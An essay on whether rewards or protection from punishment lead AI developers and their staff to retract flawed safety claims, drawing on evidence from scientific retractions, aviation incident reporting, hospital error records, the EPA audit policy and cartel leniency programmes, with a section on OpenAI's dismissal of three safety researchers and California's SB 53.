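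A company's managers may also have different interests from its shareholders. Arlen and Kraakman assume that firms try to maximise profit, but acknowledge that managers of public companies bear much of the burden of policing while shareholders pay the fine. The manager who approved a system card may lose a promotion if the company retracts it, and may have left by the time anyone else finds the error. Waiving the company's fine does not help that manager. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 2012) concludes that deterring corporate crime generally requires penalties for both individuals and companies. A reward for retraction may similarly fail if only the company receives it.

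The hardest assumption to defend is that everyone can tell a true claim from a false one. Kaplow and Shavell allow for mistakes by the authority, which make self-reporting more valuable because the authority needs more examinations to deter offenders and saves more of them when an offender confesses. But the offenders in their model still know what they have done. A developer that finds its grader was broken is in nearly the same position, but one that rated a risk "very low" often isn't. If its evidence doesn't support the rating, as METR found in Anthropic's case, it can publish a less reassuring rating as a new estimate, instead of staying silent or conceding that the old one was wrong.

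## Do scientists who retract their own work lose by it?

A scientist who finds a serious mistake in a published paper faces much the same choice as the developer with the broken grader. The scientist can withdraw the paper, or keep quiet and hope nobody else notices. Journals have retracted tens of thousands of papers, enough for economists to compare authors who came forward with authors who did not. AI developers have retracted far too few claims for such a comparison.

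### How a journal retracts a paper

A paper's authors, their employer or the journal's editors can start a retraction (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, *The Career Effects of Scandal*, 2015). The editor then decides whether to retract. Many journals follow the advice of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a British charity. Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), an editor should retract a paper when readers can no longer rely on its findings, whether because of an honest mistake or misconduct. The stated purpose is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors".

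Editors publish a correction instead of a retraction when an error is small and the conclusions still hold, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*. COPE recommends an "expression of concern" to warn readers in the meantime if the editor has credible doubts but not enough evidence, or expects an investigation to take months.

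*La retractación de artículos científicos* (Gómez, 2026), by the editor of a Colombian medical journal, says that a retraction notice should be clearly labelled as one, identify who is retracting the paper and explain why in neutral terms. The notice and the paper should link to each other, and the paper normally stays online with a visible mark. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* adds that, under the current COPE guidelines, the notice should mention any relevant outside investigation and be free to read. With permission, it can also name the person who raised the problem.

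Editors often don't explain in a retraction notice why the paper was retracted. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that a notice sometimes says only that the journal has retracted the paper. *Retractions of publications in radiomics*, a study of retractions in a branch of medical imaging, found that 11 of 20 notices used standard wording that did not reveal whether anyone had made a mistake or cheated. Azoulay and colleagues think some notices are vague because journals want to avoid lawsuits. Researchers studying the effects of honest retractions therefore first have to work out which retractions were honest.

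### What happens to the authors' other papers

The most encouraging evidence for a developer considering a retraction comes from *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013). They tracked citations to unretracted papers that scientists had published before having another paper retracted. Researchers cite papers they trust, so a fall in citations to this earlier work suggests that the scientists have lost credibility. Because citations normally decline as papers age, they compared each paper with closely matched controls, which Clancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, describes as papers from the same field that had followed a similar citation path.

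After a single retraction, citations to each of the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the controls. The loss extended to papers up to ten years old, but it disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

Only a minority of retractions seem to come at the authors' request. Matsubara (2025), a Japanese obstetrician, read 60 recent retraction notices in his field for *A Personal Note on "Retraction Notes"* and found that authors had requested only six of the retractions. In three of those six, they asked only after someone else raised concerns. A regulator that credited developers for every retraction would therefore reward some made only after outsiders found a problem.

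Azoulay and colleagues found that innocence of misconduct helped scientists less than self-reporting did in the study by Lu's team. They followed 376 faculty members at American medical schools who had a paper retracted, and 759 others who had published in the same issues of the same journals. They left out earlier papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, because readers might abandon the topic without thinking less of the author. Citations to the remaining papers fell by 10.7% overall, by 17.6% after misconduct and by 8.2% after an honest mistake. The gap between the two groups of authors seemed to widen over the following years.

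The authors' standing mattered mainly in cases of misconduct. The table gives the estimates as percentage falls in citations, with standing measured first by earlier citations and then by research funding.

| Standing before the retraction | Honest mistake | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter by citations | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Other three quarters by citations | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Top quarter by funding | 2.7% | 18.1% |
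| Other three quarters by funding | 12.6% | 14.1% |

These subgroups are small, and the 2.7% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The safest conclusion is that eminent scientists lose much more for misconduct than for a mistake.

Lu's team found no loss for self-reported errors and Azoulay's team found an 8.2% loss for honest ones, but both results can be right. Critics discover some honest errors, so the 8.2% averages authors who reported their own errors with authors whom others corrected. Lu's team also covered all the sciences, while Azoulay's team covered only established medical researchers. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that customers will forgive an innocent error.

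Retractions can hurt junior scientists more than their eminent co-authors. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2013) compared co-authors of the same retracted paper and found that the eminent ones lost few citations after misconduct. According to Azoulay, their junior colleagues often suffered badly, and some of their careers ended. Readers know a good deal about a senior scientist and can put one bad paper down to chance, but they may know little else about a doctoral student. Jin's team excluded self-reported errors, so the study doesn't show whether a voluntary retraction protects junior authors too.

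### Did confessing help, or were the errors more innocent?

Scientists choose whether to report themselves, and those with something shameful to hide are less likely to do so. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a study by Nath and colleagues of 395 articles retracted between 1982 and 2002. Authors were more likely to retract their own paper when the cause was a mistake than when it was misconduct. Retractions for mistakes also came sooner, after an average of 2.0 years, compared with 3.3 for misconduct. If self-reported errors are mostly innocent and recent, the scientists who made them might have kept their citations no matter who reported the errors. Lu's comparison does not rule this out, because it matched papers by their citation histories and not by how serious their errors were.

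There is still a good reason to think that confessing itself could help. Azoulay and colleagues model readers who revise their opinion of a scientist using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose readers think a scientist is 80% likely to be reliable, and that unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the probability that this scientist is reliable becomes

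0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2α).

With α at 2, it falls to 67%. With α at 25, which might describe fraud, it falls to 14%.

The model assumes that α is at least 1, so a retraction cannot improve a reputation. A self-reported retraction could be an exception, because it shows that the scientist made an error and reported it. Suppose unreliable scientists make twice as many serious errors as reliable ones but are only a quarter as likely to report each of them. They then produce half as many self-reported retractions, so α is 0.5, and the probability that the scientist is reliable rises from 80% to 89%.

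This benefit exists only while careless people rarely confess. If a reward led them to confess as readily as careful people, α would return to 2 and a confession would lower the probability to 67% again. A regulator that rewards retractions could therefore weaken the good impression that a voluntary retraction makes.

Unlike citation studies, surveys can hold the error constant. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate an imaginary researcher who had published an interesting result, and then to rate the same researcher again after various later events. If the researcher repeated the study, failed to get the result and published the failure, ratings of ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of ethics by 0.44. If the researcher dismissed the failure, ratings of ability fell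 by 0.34 and ratings of ethics by 0.29. A smaller group of 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers.

So people do seem to admire someone for admitting an error, at least in the abstract. But a result that fails to repeat may just have been bad luck, and respondents might be less generous to someone who had used a broken grader for five months. The respondents also had nothing at stake, whereas a hospital that had relied on the false result might admire the developer's honesty and still cancel the contract.

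### Why so few speak up

Far more scientists doubt their own findings than retract them. After one psychologist publicly disowned her research on "power poses", colleagues started the Loss-of-Confidence Project to make such admissions more normal. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) report that 44% of the 316 scientists who answered the project's anonymous survey had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. When they described the case for which they felt most responsible, only 17% said their doubts were on the public record. Those who had gone public had usually done so in a later paper, a talk or a social media post that had no link to the original.

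The project also invited psychologists to publish signed statements about findings they had lost faith in because of their own mistakes, and it received 13. One author had discovered a programming error, and several admitted trying different analyses and reporting the most favourable. In the survey, about 12% of respondents had a finding that would have qualified for such a statement. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through online psychology groups, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general. But they suggest that authors publish retractions for only a small fraction of the errors they know of or suspect.

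Among those who had kept their doubts private, 68% said they weren't sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% worried about hurting their co-authors. A quarter had no suitable place to publish a correction, and a quarter didn't know how to word one. Only 24% mentioned how others would see them. People may understate their concern for their reputation in a survey, but if these answers are roughly right, a reward would address the concerns of a minority. A developer that suspects its weapons test was faulty but can't prove it may benefit more from an accepted way to express doubt, such as the journals' expression of concern, than from a lower fine.

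Scientists also probably overestimate how much admitting an error will damage their reputation. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding. Some imagined that the finding was their own and predicted how colleagues would judge them, and others said how they would judge a colleague. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most damage, the predictions averaged 2.87 and the judgments 2.24.

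This gap may partly arise because people describe themselves as more forgiving than they are. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* also argues that the fears may have some basis, because respondents to Ebersole's survey thought somewhat less of a researcher whose result another team could not reproduce.

Fetterman and Sassenberg also varied whether the scientist admitted having been wrong. Colleagues judged the damage at 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 without one. Those who imagined that the finding was their own predicted almost the same damage either way, 2.85 with an admission and 2.90 without. They generally didn't expect an admission to harm them, but they didn't realise that it would help, so publishing evidence about how colleagues react might encourage more retractions at very little cost.

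The experience can still be miserable. Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, surveyed 97 researchers whose papers had been retracted over data-handling errors. Nearly half (47%) reported "extreme stress", the highest point on the scale. Colleagues had told some of them that they were sabotaging themselves. A few swore never to ask for a retraction again, and one now teaches students never to admit an error. Others were pleasantly surprised, including one whose journal let the team submit a corrected version. Fewer than 5% of those contacted replied, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to do so. About three quarters of the 97 had changed how they worked, so the retractions may at least have prevented some later mistakes.

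### A separate name for honest withdrawal

Since readers associate retraction with fraud, several researchers have proposed a different label for retractions by honest authors. According to Kovacs and colleagues, Daniele Fanelli suggested in 2016 that journals let authors sign their own retractions to show that the error was honest. Rohrer and colleagues mention "voluntary withdrawal" as a possible name.

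Journals have not generally adopted any of these labels. COPE published revised guidelines on 4 September 2025. The list of changes includes new advice on batch retractions and on communicating with authors, but no category for honest withdrawal. Eight days later, a Japanese medical journal published a letter in which Matsubara asked editors to add "Authors' Request" to the titles of honest-withdrawal notices.

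The closest existing practice is retraction with republication, which Gómez describes in his October 2026 editorial. If an honest error, such as a wrong calculation, changes the conclusions but the underlying research is sound, the journal can review a corrected version and publish it with an explanation. The authors give up the false result but still have a published paper. For a developer, the equivalent would be to rerun the weapons test with a working grader and publish the new result alongside the retraction.

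An "honest withdrawal" label would need checking, because it would be most valuable to authors who didn't deserve it. An author who learned that a critic was about to publish could quickly request the label. The editor would have to find out who noticed the error, when they noticed it, and whether it was innocent.

A notice helps only if readers see it, whatever it is called. According to Clancy, retracted papers receive 45% as many citations as comparable papers within a year, and the share later falls to 20%. These figures come from older retractions. In a sample of 20 papers, most of the remaining citations came from authors who seemed to know about the retraction or weren't relying on the findings. Notices are more likely to miss readers outside science. Rohrer and colleagues describe a German weekly newspaper that relied on a finding in 2018 without knowing that a later paper had corrected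 it. Gómez was still warning in 2026 that retracted results can enter new studies and clinical decisions when notices are incomplete. He recommends that journals send the paper's status to databases in a standard form, so that it appears wherever people find the paper.

### Where companies differ

Lu's finding is about an author's other papers, and the retracted paper itself still loses most of its citations. In the closest parallel for a developer, customers may go on trusting its other safety claims after a voluntary retraction, but they will stop relying on the one it withdrew. If a large contract depended on that claim, the developer could lose the contract even if it kept its reputation.

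A scientist's readers also lose nothing by continuing to cite the older work, whereas a developer's customers risk money and perhaps people's safety. Shareholders may sue over a drop in the share price, and a regulator can quote the retraction notice in a complaint. Journals already word their notices vaguely to avoid legal trouble, and a developer's lawyers have more reason to insist on vague wording. A retraction can also cast doubt on a larger share of a developer's work. The 376 authors in Azoulay's study had published an average of 63 earlier papers on other topics, while a developer may have only a handful of current system cards, several of them based on the same tests.

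A developer's retraction may also hurt other developers. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, found that citations to related papers fell by 5 to 10% after a retraction, and by more after fraud. If several companies use the same weapons test, the first to announce that its grader is broken will raise doubts about the others' results.

Most importantly, a developer, unlike a scientist, publishes its safety claims without an editor. COPE gives editors the final decision partly to limit the influence of the publisher's business interests. An AI company is both author and publisher, so it decides whether an error deserves a retraction, how much to explain and whether the old version stays online. An outside auditor could take over some of this work, but would need access to the company's internal records to tell whether the company acted before or after someone complained.

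## Does protection from punishment make people report mistakes?

In the hypothetical weapons case, the company could retract its claim only because an engineer found the broken grader and told someone. That engineer might have built the grader, or reporting it might embarrass the manager who approved the system card. Aviation regulators have tried for half a century to get people in this position to speak up, mostly by promising not to punish them.

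### Why American pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aviation and punishes pilots who break them. In May 1975, it began asking pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards. It promised not to discipline those who reported promptly, according to the agency's chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). Six months later, it had received no reports. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, recounts that the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces pilots' distrust to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions. Pilots who had supplied information for the study believed the agency had manipulated the data or left some out.

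In April 1976, NASA, which researches aviation but cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, took over collecting the reports. It received 1,464 in the first quarter of the new Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA had already been offering immunity, so immunity alone can't explain the increase. Pilots apparently also needed a recipient they trusted. The FAA had also persuaded the main pilots' and controllers' organisations to recommend the system, partly by agreeing to keep airlines' names out of the database, and this may also have contributed. Eisenbraun puts the increase at about tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with a starting point of zero.

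The reporting form has a detachable strip that identifies the sender. NASA first checks for reports of crimes or accidents and forwards those to the authorities with the sender's name attached. For any other report, an analyst may call the sender for details. NASA then mails the strip back as proof of filing and deletes everything in the text that could identify the sender or anyone else involved. In Eisenbraun's day, NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours. According to an FAA circular, NASA keeps no copy of the strip. A subpoena like Alabama's, which demanded the name of every OpenAI employee who had raised a concern about a model test, would therefore yield hardly any names from NASA's files.

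If the FAA learns of the same incident from someone else, it can still investigate and record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot meets four conditions (NASA, 2021). The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. And the pilot must prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date they knew or should have known about it.

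The last condition would suit safety claims well. An engineer who discovers in June that a January test was faulty would then have ten days to report it, unless the fault was so obvious that someone should have noticed it in January.

These conditions are stricter than the original ones. Until 1979, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, wanted to abolish the immunity. He told Congress that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank report forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Defenders of the system replied that such abuse was rare and that the FAA had caused part of the problem. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the agency, found that about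 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about them within the 45 days allowed.

Under the compromise, immunity covers only the person who files the report. A controller who reports a colleague's mistake no longer protects that colleague from punishment, and so may hesitate to report it. According to Bond's own figures, observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. Similarly, the engineer at an AI company who finds a fault in a grader may not be the one who wrote the grader.

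### What happened to the number of reports

From 1 January 1968 to 31 December 1971, the FAA did not punish pilots who reported near-collisions. Eisenbraun writes that reports "fell dramatically" once this immunity ended, and that the FAA abandoned the programme because it received too few reports to be useful.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Eisenbraun gives no figures and says the immunity ended after about a year, but it lasted four years according to the FAA's chronology. The account comes from a 1979 congressional hearing where aviation groups were defending immunity in the newer system. The FAA said it ended the immunity because later reports had only confirmed what it learned in the first year, so it may also have stopped encouraging pilots to send them.

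Even with immunity in force, pilots' reports gave a misleading picture of the danger. Most of the hazardous near-collisions they reported in 1968 happened in busy airspace near large airports with air traffic control. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that most of that year's 38 collisions happened in quiet airspace around airports without air traffic control.

In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers complained that colleagues were hiding "losses of separation", cases where two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, because they feared punishment. Parliament changed the law, and from August 2001 controllers and pilots who reported an incident within 72 hours were protected from prosecution and from discipline by their employer. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists the exceptions, which include accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance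 abuse. Only the incident investigators see the reporter's name, and revealing it without authority is an offence. An employer may still retrain a controller or withdraw a certificate, but only for safety reasons, not as punishment.

Danish air traffic control received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group that wrote a guide to reporting in aviation. Losses of separation rose much less, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

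This increase could mean that controllers had become more candid, were reporting more trivial matters or were making more mistakes. Danish controllers can't have started making 65 times as many mistakes, so a rise in mistakes explains little of it. Most of the new reports concerned less serious events. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have been losses of separation, whereas the new rules also required controllers to report equipment failures and departures from procedure. The rise in reported losses of separation is more informative because those events were already reportable. It suggests that controllers had previously not reported most of them, unless the losses themselves also rose sharply.

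However, Denmark made failing to report punishable by a fine at the same time as it removed the punishment for reporting. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) credits the reforms as a whole with the improvement, without trying to separate their effects. Controllers also had a practical reason to report, because pilots had to report the same events, and a pilot's report left the controller exposed unless the controller filed one too. Investigators could have learned more by using radar recordings to count losses of separation before and after the change, then calculating what share controllers had reported in each period.

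A Dutch case points the same way, and a new duty to report can't explain it, because the number of reports fell. In 1998, an airliner taking off from Amsterdam had to stop when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case, and the court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. According to the aviation journalist Moxon, controllers' reports then fell by half. The people who cited this figure were discussing how to encourage open reporting, so they had an argument to support. But if the figure is right, a prosecution can discourage reporting even when it ends without a penalty.

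### How far the protection should go

Many aviation organisations now aim for a "just culture". In GAIN's definition, people feel safe to report their errors and know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. One way to draw that line is the substitution test, a step in the psychologist James Reason's procedure for judging unsafe acts. The investigator considers whether another person with the same training and experience would have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the person achieves little. If not, the investigator asks whether poor training or selection was responsible before considering negligence.

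GAIN also quotes the American Law Institute's argument, in its model criminal code, that people who know they may be convicted for carelessness have an extra reason to take care. The reporting figures can't settle whether this is right, because they count reports and don't show whether Danish controllers became more or less careful once they were safe from punishment. GAIN's four case studies can't settle it either, because they cover organisations that had adopted or tried the approach and include no comparable organisations that had not.

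Protection also helps some people less than others. A more recent article on SKYbrary warns of "substantial underreporting beyond pilots" among aviation workers. A pilot has a licence that the FAA can suspend, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable. An AI engineer has no such licence and is more likely to fear punishment by an employer than by the state. The Danish law is a better model for AI engineers than the American one because it also protects people from discipline at work.

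### Better hospital teams, more recorded errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded error rates in units whose members rated their nurse manager and team more highly. She had expected the best-led teams to have the fewest errors. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in a punitive unit recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old" after making a mistake, while managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

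Edmondson concluded that a recorded error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. Suppose one unit makes 100 errors and reports 20% of them, while another makes 60 and reports 60%. The first records 20 errors and the second 36, so the more dangerous unit will look safer to anyone who compares the records. The study's eight units are too few to show how common such reversals are, and it can't prove that good leadership caused the extra reports. But it does show that a low count can't be taken as a sign of safety.

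After the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers over a strike in 1981, the FAA repeatedly and wrongly cited a falling number of near-collision reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. According to *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress (Moore, 1987), a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the national database. The FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475, and for 1984 from 299 to 589. Near-collision reports had actually been rising since the strike. But the rise didn't prove that flying had become more dangerous either. In 1985 pilots reported 758 near-collisions, but there were only 24 collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

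A regulator should therefore not judge an AI developer's record by the number of corrections it has issued. It would learn more by checking a random sample of the developer's claims and measuring what share of the errors it finds the developer had already corrected. A developer that hides its errors would do badly on this check, even if it had issued few corrections.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

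On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the newspaper that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He said talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and the letter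 said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI denied this on 9 October, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the three had shared, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a rule that any careful company would have, such as one protecting security details, or punishing them for being too open with an evaluator.

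The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had damaged a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. That damage could happen whichever account is right. The Dutch controllers reported less even after a case that ended without punishment, whereas these three researchers lost their jobs. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the researchers did wrong may avoid contact with METR that OpenAI would have allowed. An evaluator that depends on what staff tell it would then find fewer false safety claims, and OpenAI would have less reason to retract any before someone exposed them.

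The case differs from aviation because, as far as anyone has said publicly, the three were not reporting their own mistakes or a false claim in a system card. It shows what can happen to employees over their dealings with an outside evaluator, but it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats an engineer who admits to building a faulty test.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. It also may not use a confidentiality policy to stop them from reporting. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and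 convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But SB 53 covers only reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. It does not mention outside evaluators such as METR. The law would protect an employee for telling the attorney general about a false weapons claim but not for telling METR, even if METR is better able to check the claim.

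SB 53 may also fail to protect the engineer who finds the broken grader. An honest and reasonable January claim would not have violated the act, so the engineer may have no violation to report. The engineer could still argue that the hidden weapons risk is a specific and substantial danger, but that is harder to establish than a bug in a grader. If the engineer also built the grader, the act protects only against punishment for the report, so the developer could still dismiss the engineer for careless work if it could prove that it would have done so anyway. A Danish controller who reported an honest error in time would not face that risk.

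## Do companies report themselves when penalties are reduced?

Immunity for a pilot protects one person, but American agencies also offer lower penalties to companies that confess to pollution, price-fixing or other corporate crimes.

### Waiving the punishment but not the profit

In the early 1990s, several companies told American regulators that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), the companies received large fines, and industry began asking for protection. By August 2001, 26 states had passed laws that kept companies' own environmental audits out of court, gave immunity to companies that confessed, or both. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought such laws went too far and in 1995 made a narrower offer, known as the audit policy.

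An environmental fine has two parts. One punishes the company, and the other takes back what it gained by breaking the rule, for example by putting off buying new filters. EPA waives the whole punitive part for a company that meets nine conditions, but it can still collect the gain.

The company must have found the violation through an audit or a compliance system, not through monitoring that the law already required. It must report the violation in writing within 21 days, and before EPA, another regulator or a third party would probably have discovered it. It normally has 60 days from discovery to repair the damage, and it must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. A company can't use the policy if a similar violation occurred at the same site in the past three years, or if the violation is part of a pattern across its sites in the past five. The policy also excludes violations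 that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent danger or broke an existing order.

A company that found the violation by luck but meets the other eight conditions still gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part of the penalty. The 21-day deadline starts running when any employee has reasonable grounds to think there may be a violation, so managers can't delay it by ignoring their engineers. EPA also promises not to routinely request companies' audit reports, which makes it less risky for them to look for problems.

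These terms have hardly changed. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe the same discounts and deadlines in the 2000 version of the policy, and EPA was still applying them in 2026.

### Mostly paperwork

In 1998, EPA publicised 600 violations revealed under the policy. In 511 of them, the telephone company GTE had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Ten other telecommunications companies soon settled about 1,300 more violations, again mostly reporting failures.

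Pfaff and Sanchirico checked whether such cases were typical. They compared 137 cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 confessed violations, with more than 20,000 violations that EPA had pursued in the usual way. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the confessed violations but only 17% of the others. The average proposed fine, before any discount, was $5,674 per confessed violation, compared with $17,800 in the agency's own proceedings and $527,236 in court.

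Three very large cases accounted for over 40% of the confessed violations, so the percentages partly reflect a few companies. But reporting failures still dominated when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case.

The way EPA calculates the discount may explain the pattern. Suppose a share x of the fine is punitive, and the company would be caught with probability p if it stayed silent. A company that confesses pays only the remaining share, 1 − x, so it saves money by confessing if

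x > 1 − p.

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Confessing therefore made financial sense if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. A factory that had saved millions on filters might face a fine that was only 30% punitive, so confessing would make sense only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 70%. The size of the total fine doesn't affect these thresholds.

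The same could happen with safety claims. If a false claim has won a developer large contracts, the developer has little reason to admit that the claim was false if the regulator will take back the profit, but letting the developer keep the profit would reward it for publishing the claim.

Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations that their data can't rule out. Missing paperwork is probably cheaper to find than a leak. Private citizens can sue over many environmental violations, and an illegal discharge generally gives them a stronger case than a form the company has since filed. Some companies may confess to small violations to keep inspectors away from larger ones. Official policy did not promise fewer inspections in return for a confession, but conversations with EPA staff left the question open.

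Companies may also have found and fixed serious violations without telling anyone, and Pfaff and Sanchirico think this might count as a success. They suggest reducing the penalty whenever a company's own audit helped the regulator detect a violation, even if the company had not disclosed it. A penalty reduction without disclosure makes sense for a leak, because the neighbours benefit from the repair even if they never hear about it, but it makes much less sense for a false safety claim, because the people who relied on the claim have to be told.

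Companies kept disclosing violations, many of them still about paperwork. By 2015 there were so many disclosures that EPA had trouble handling them promptly, so it opened an online portal, which it said at the launch left the policy's main conditions unchanged. Disclosures had risen by 75% by 2018, to about 545 a year through the portal, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018). More than half came under the emergency-planning law that had also dominated the early cases. If the portal caused the increase, making disclosure easier can produce more disclosures without a larger penalty reduction, though perhaps mostly of routine violations. The total has not grown much since. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) counts 538 disclosures and agreements with new owners, covering 957 sites.

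### Do inspections make companies confess?

In a 2008 study of the audit policy, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Toffel and Short (2007) concluded in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* that getting companies to police themselves takes substantial enforcement resources. Inspectors may choose sites that have more violations to report, which would explain part of the link between enforcement and self-reporting. A company can also learn from an inspection about rules it didn't know it was breaking.

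*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached the opposite conclusion, that inspections and enforcement did not appear to increase use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that had used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that had been caught breaking environmental law in the same period. But catching a company usually takes some kind of enforcement, so the comparison could miss an effect that would show up against companies nobody had inspected. Short and Toffel's finding seems more plausible to me than the null result, but the disagreement is a reason for caution.

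Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators also moved enforcement resources away from companies that had reported themselves. This second reward makes it more plausible that some companies confess to small violations to avoid scrutiny. On average, however, the regulators' trust was justified, because the companies that confessed and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance.

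In the 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of such improvement at sites with clean records, but no such effect at sites with a history of violations. They measured improvement by abnormal events that released toxic pollution. A confession therefore seems to be a good sign from a company that already behaves well, but a regulator shouldn't relax its checks on a repeat offender because it confessed. The leniency may not have caused the improvement, since a company that has decided to clean up may confess as part of the same plan.

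### Why only the first cartel member goes free

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division first offered leniency to cartel members in 1978 and substantially revised the programme in 1993 (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, *The Disclosure Calculus*, 2026). Since then, the first company to confess has automatically escaped prosecution if no investigation had begun, and its cooperating staff have been protected too. Later companies can negotiate lower fines but don't get immunity.

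Suppose two companies have fixed prices and each faces a $100 million fine. If both stay silent, the authorities have a 10% chance of catching them, so silence costs each company $10 million on average. Confessing first brings no fine but costs $20 million in legal bills and lost business. Neither company would confess if it trusted the other to stay silent. But if a company thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will confess first, silence costs more on average than confessing, and each company knows the other is making the same calculation.

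If every company that confessed got immunity, this pressure would mostly disappear, because a company could wait until its partner confessed and then do so on the same terms. The authorities also have little need to reward a second confession, because the first usually exposes the whole cartel.

Scott Hammond, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, said in 2001 that leniency applications had risen more than tenfold since the 1993 reform. But more applications don't necessarily mean fewer cartels, and nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore worked out how the number of cartels discovered should change over time. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump just after the reform. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because fewer cartels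 are left to find. Data on all the cartel charges brought over a 20-year period were consistent with both effects.

This is the best evidence that leniency can reduce an offence as well as produce confessions. But it comes from one reform in one country, and cartel fines also rose sharply in the later 1990s. Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder.

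Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated that even in the American programme, 80% to 90% of applications reached the Justice Department after it had opened an investigation. Leniency may have helped investigators finish these cases, but it did not alert them to the problem.

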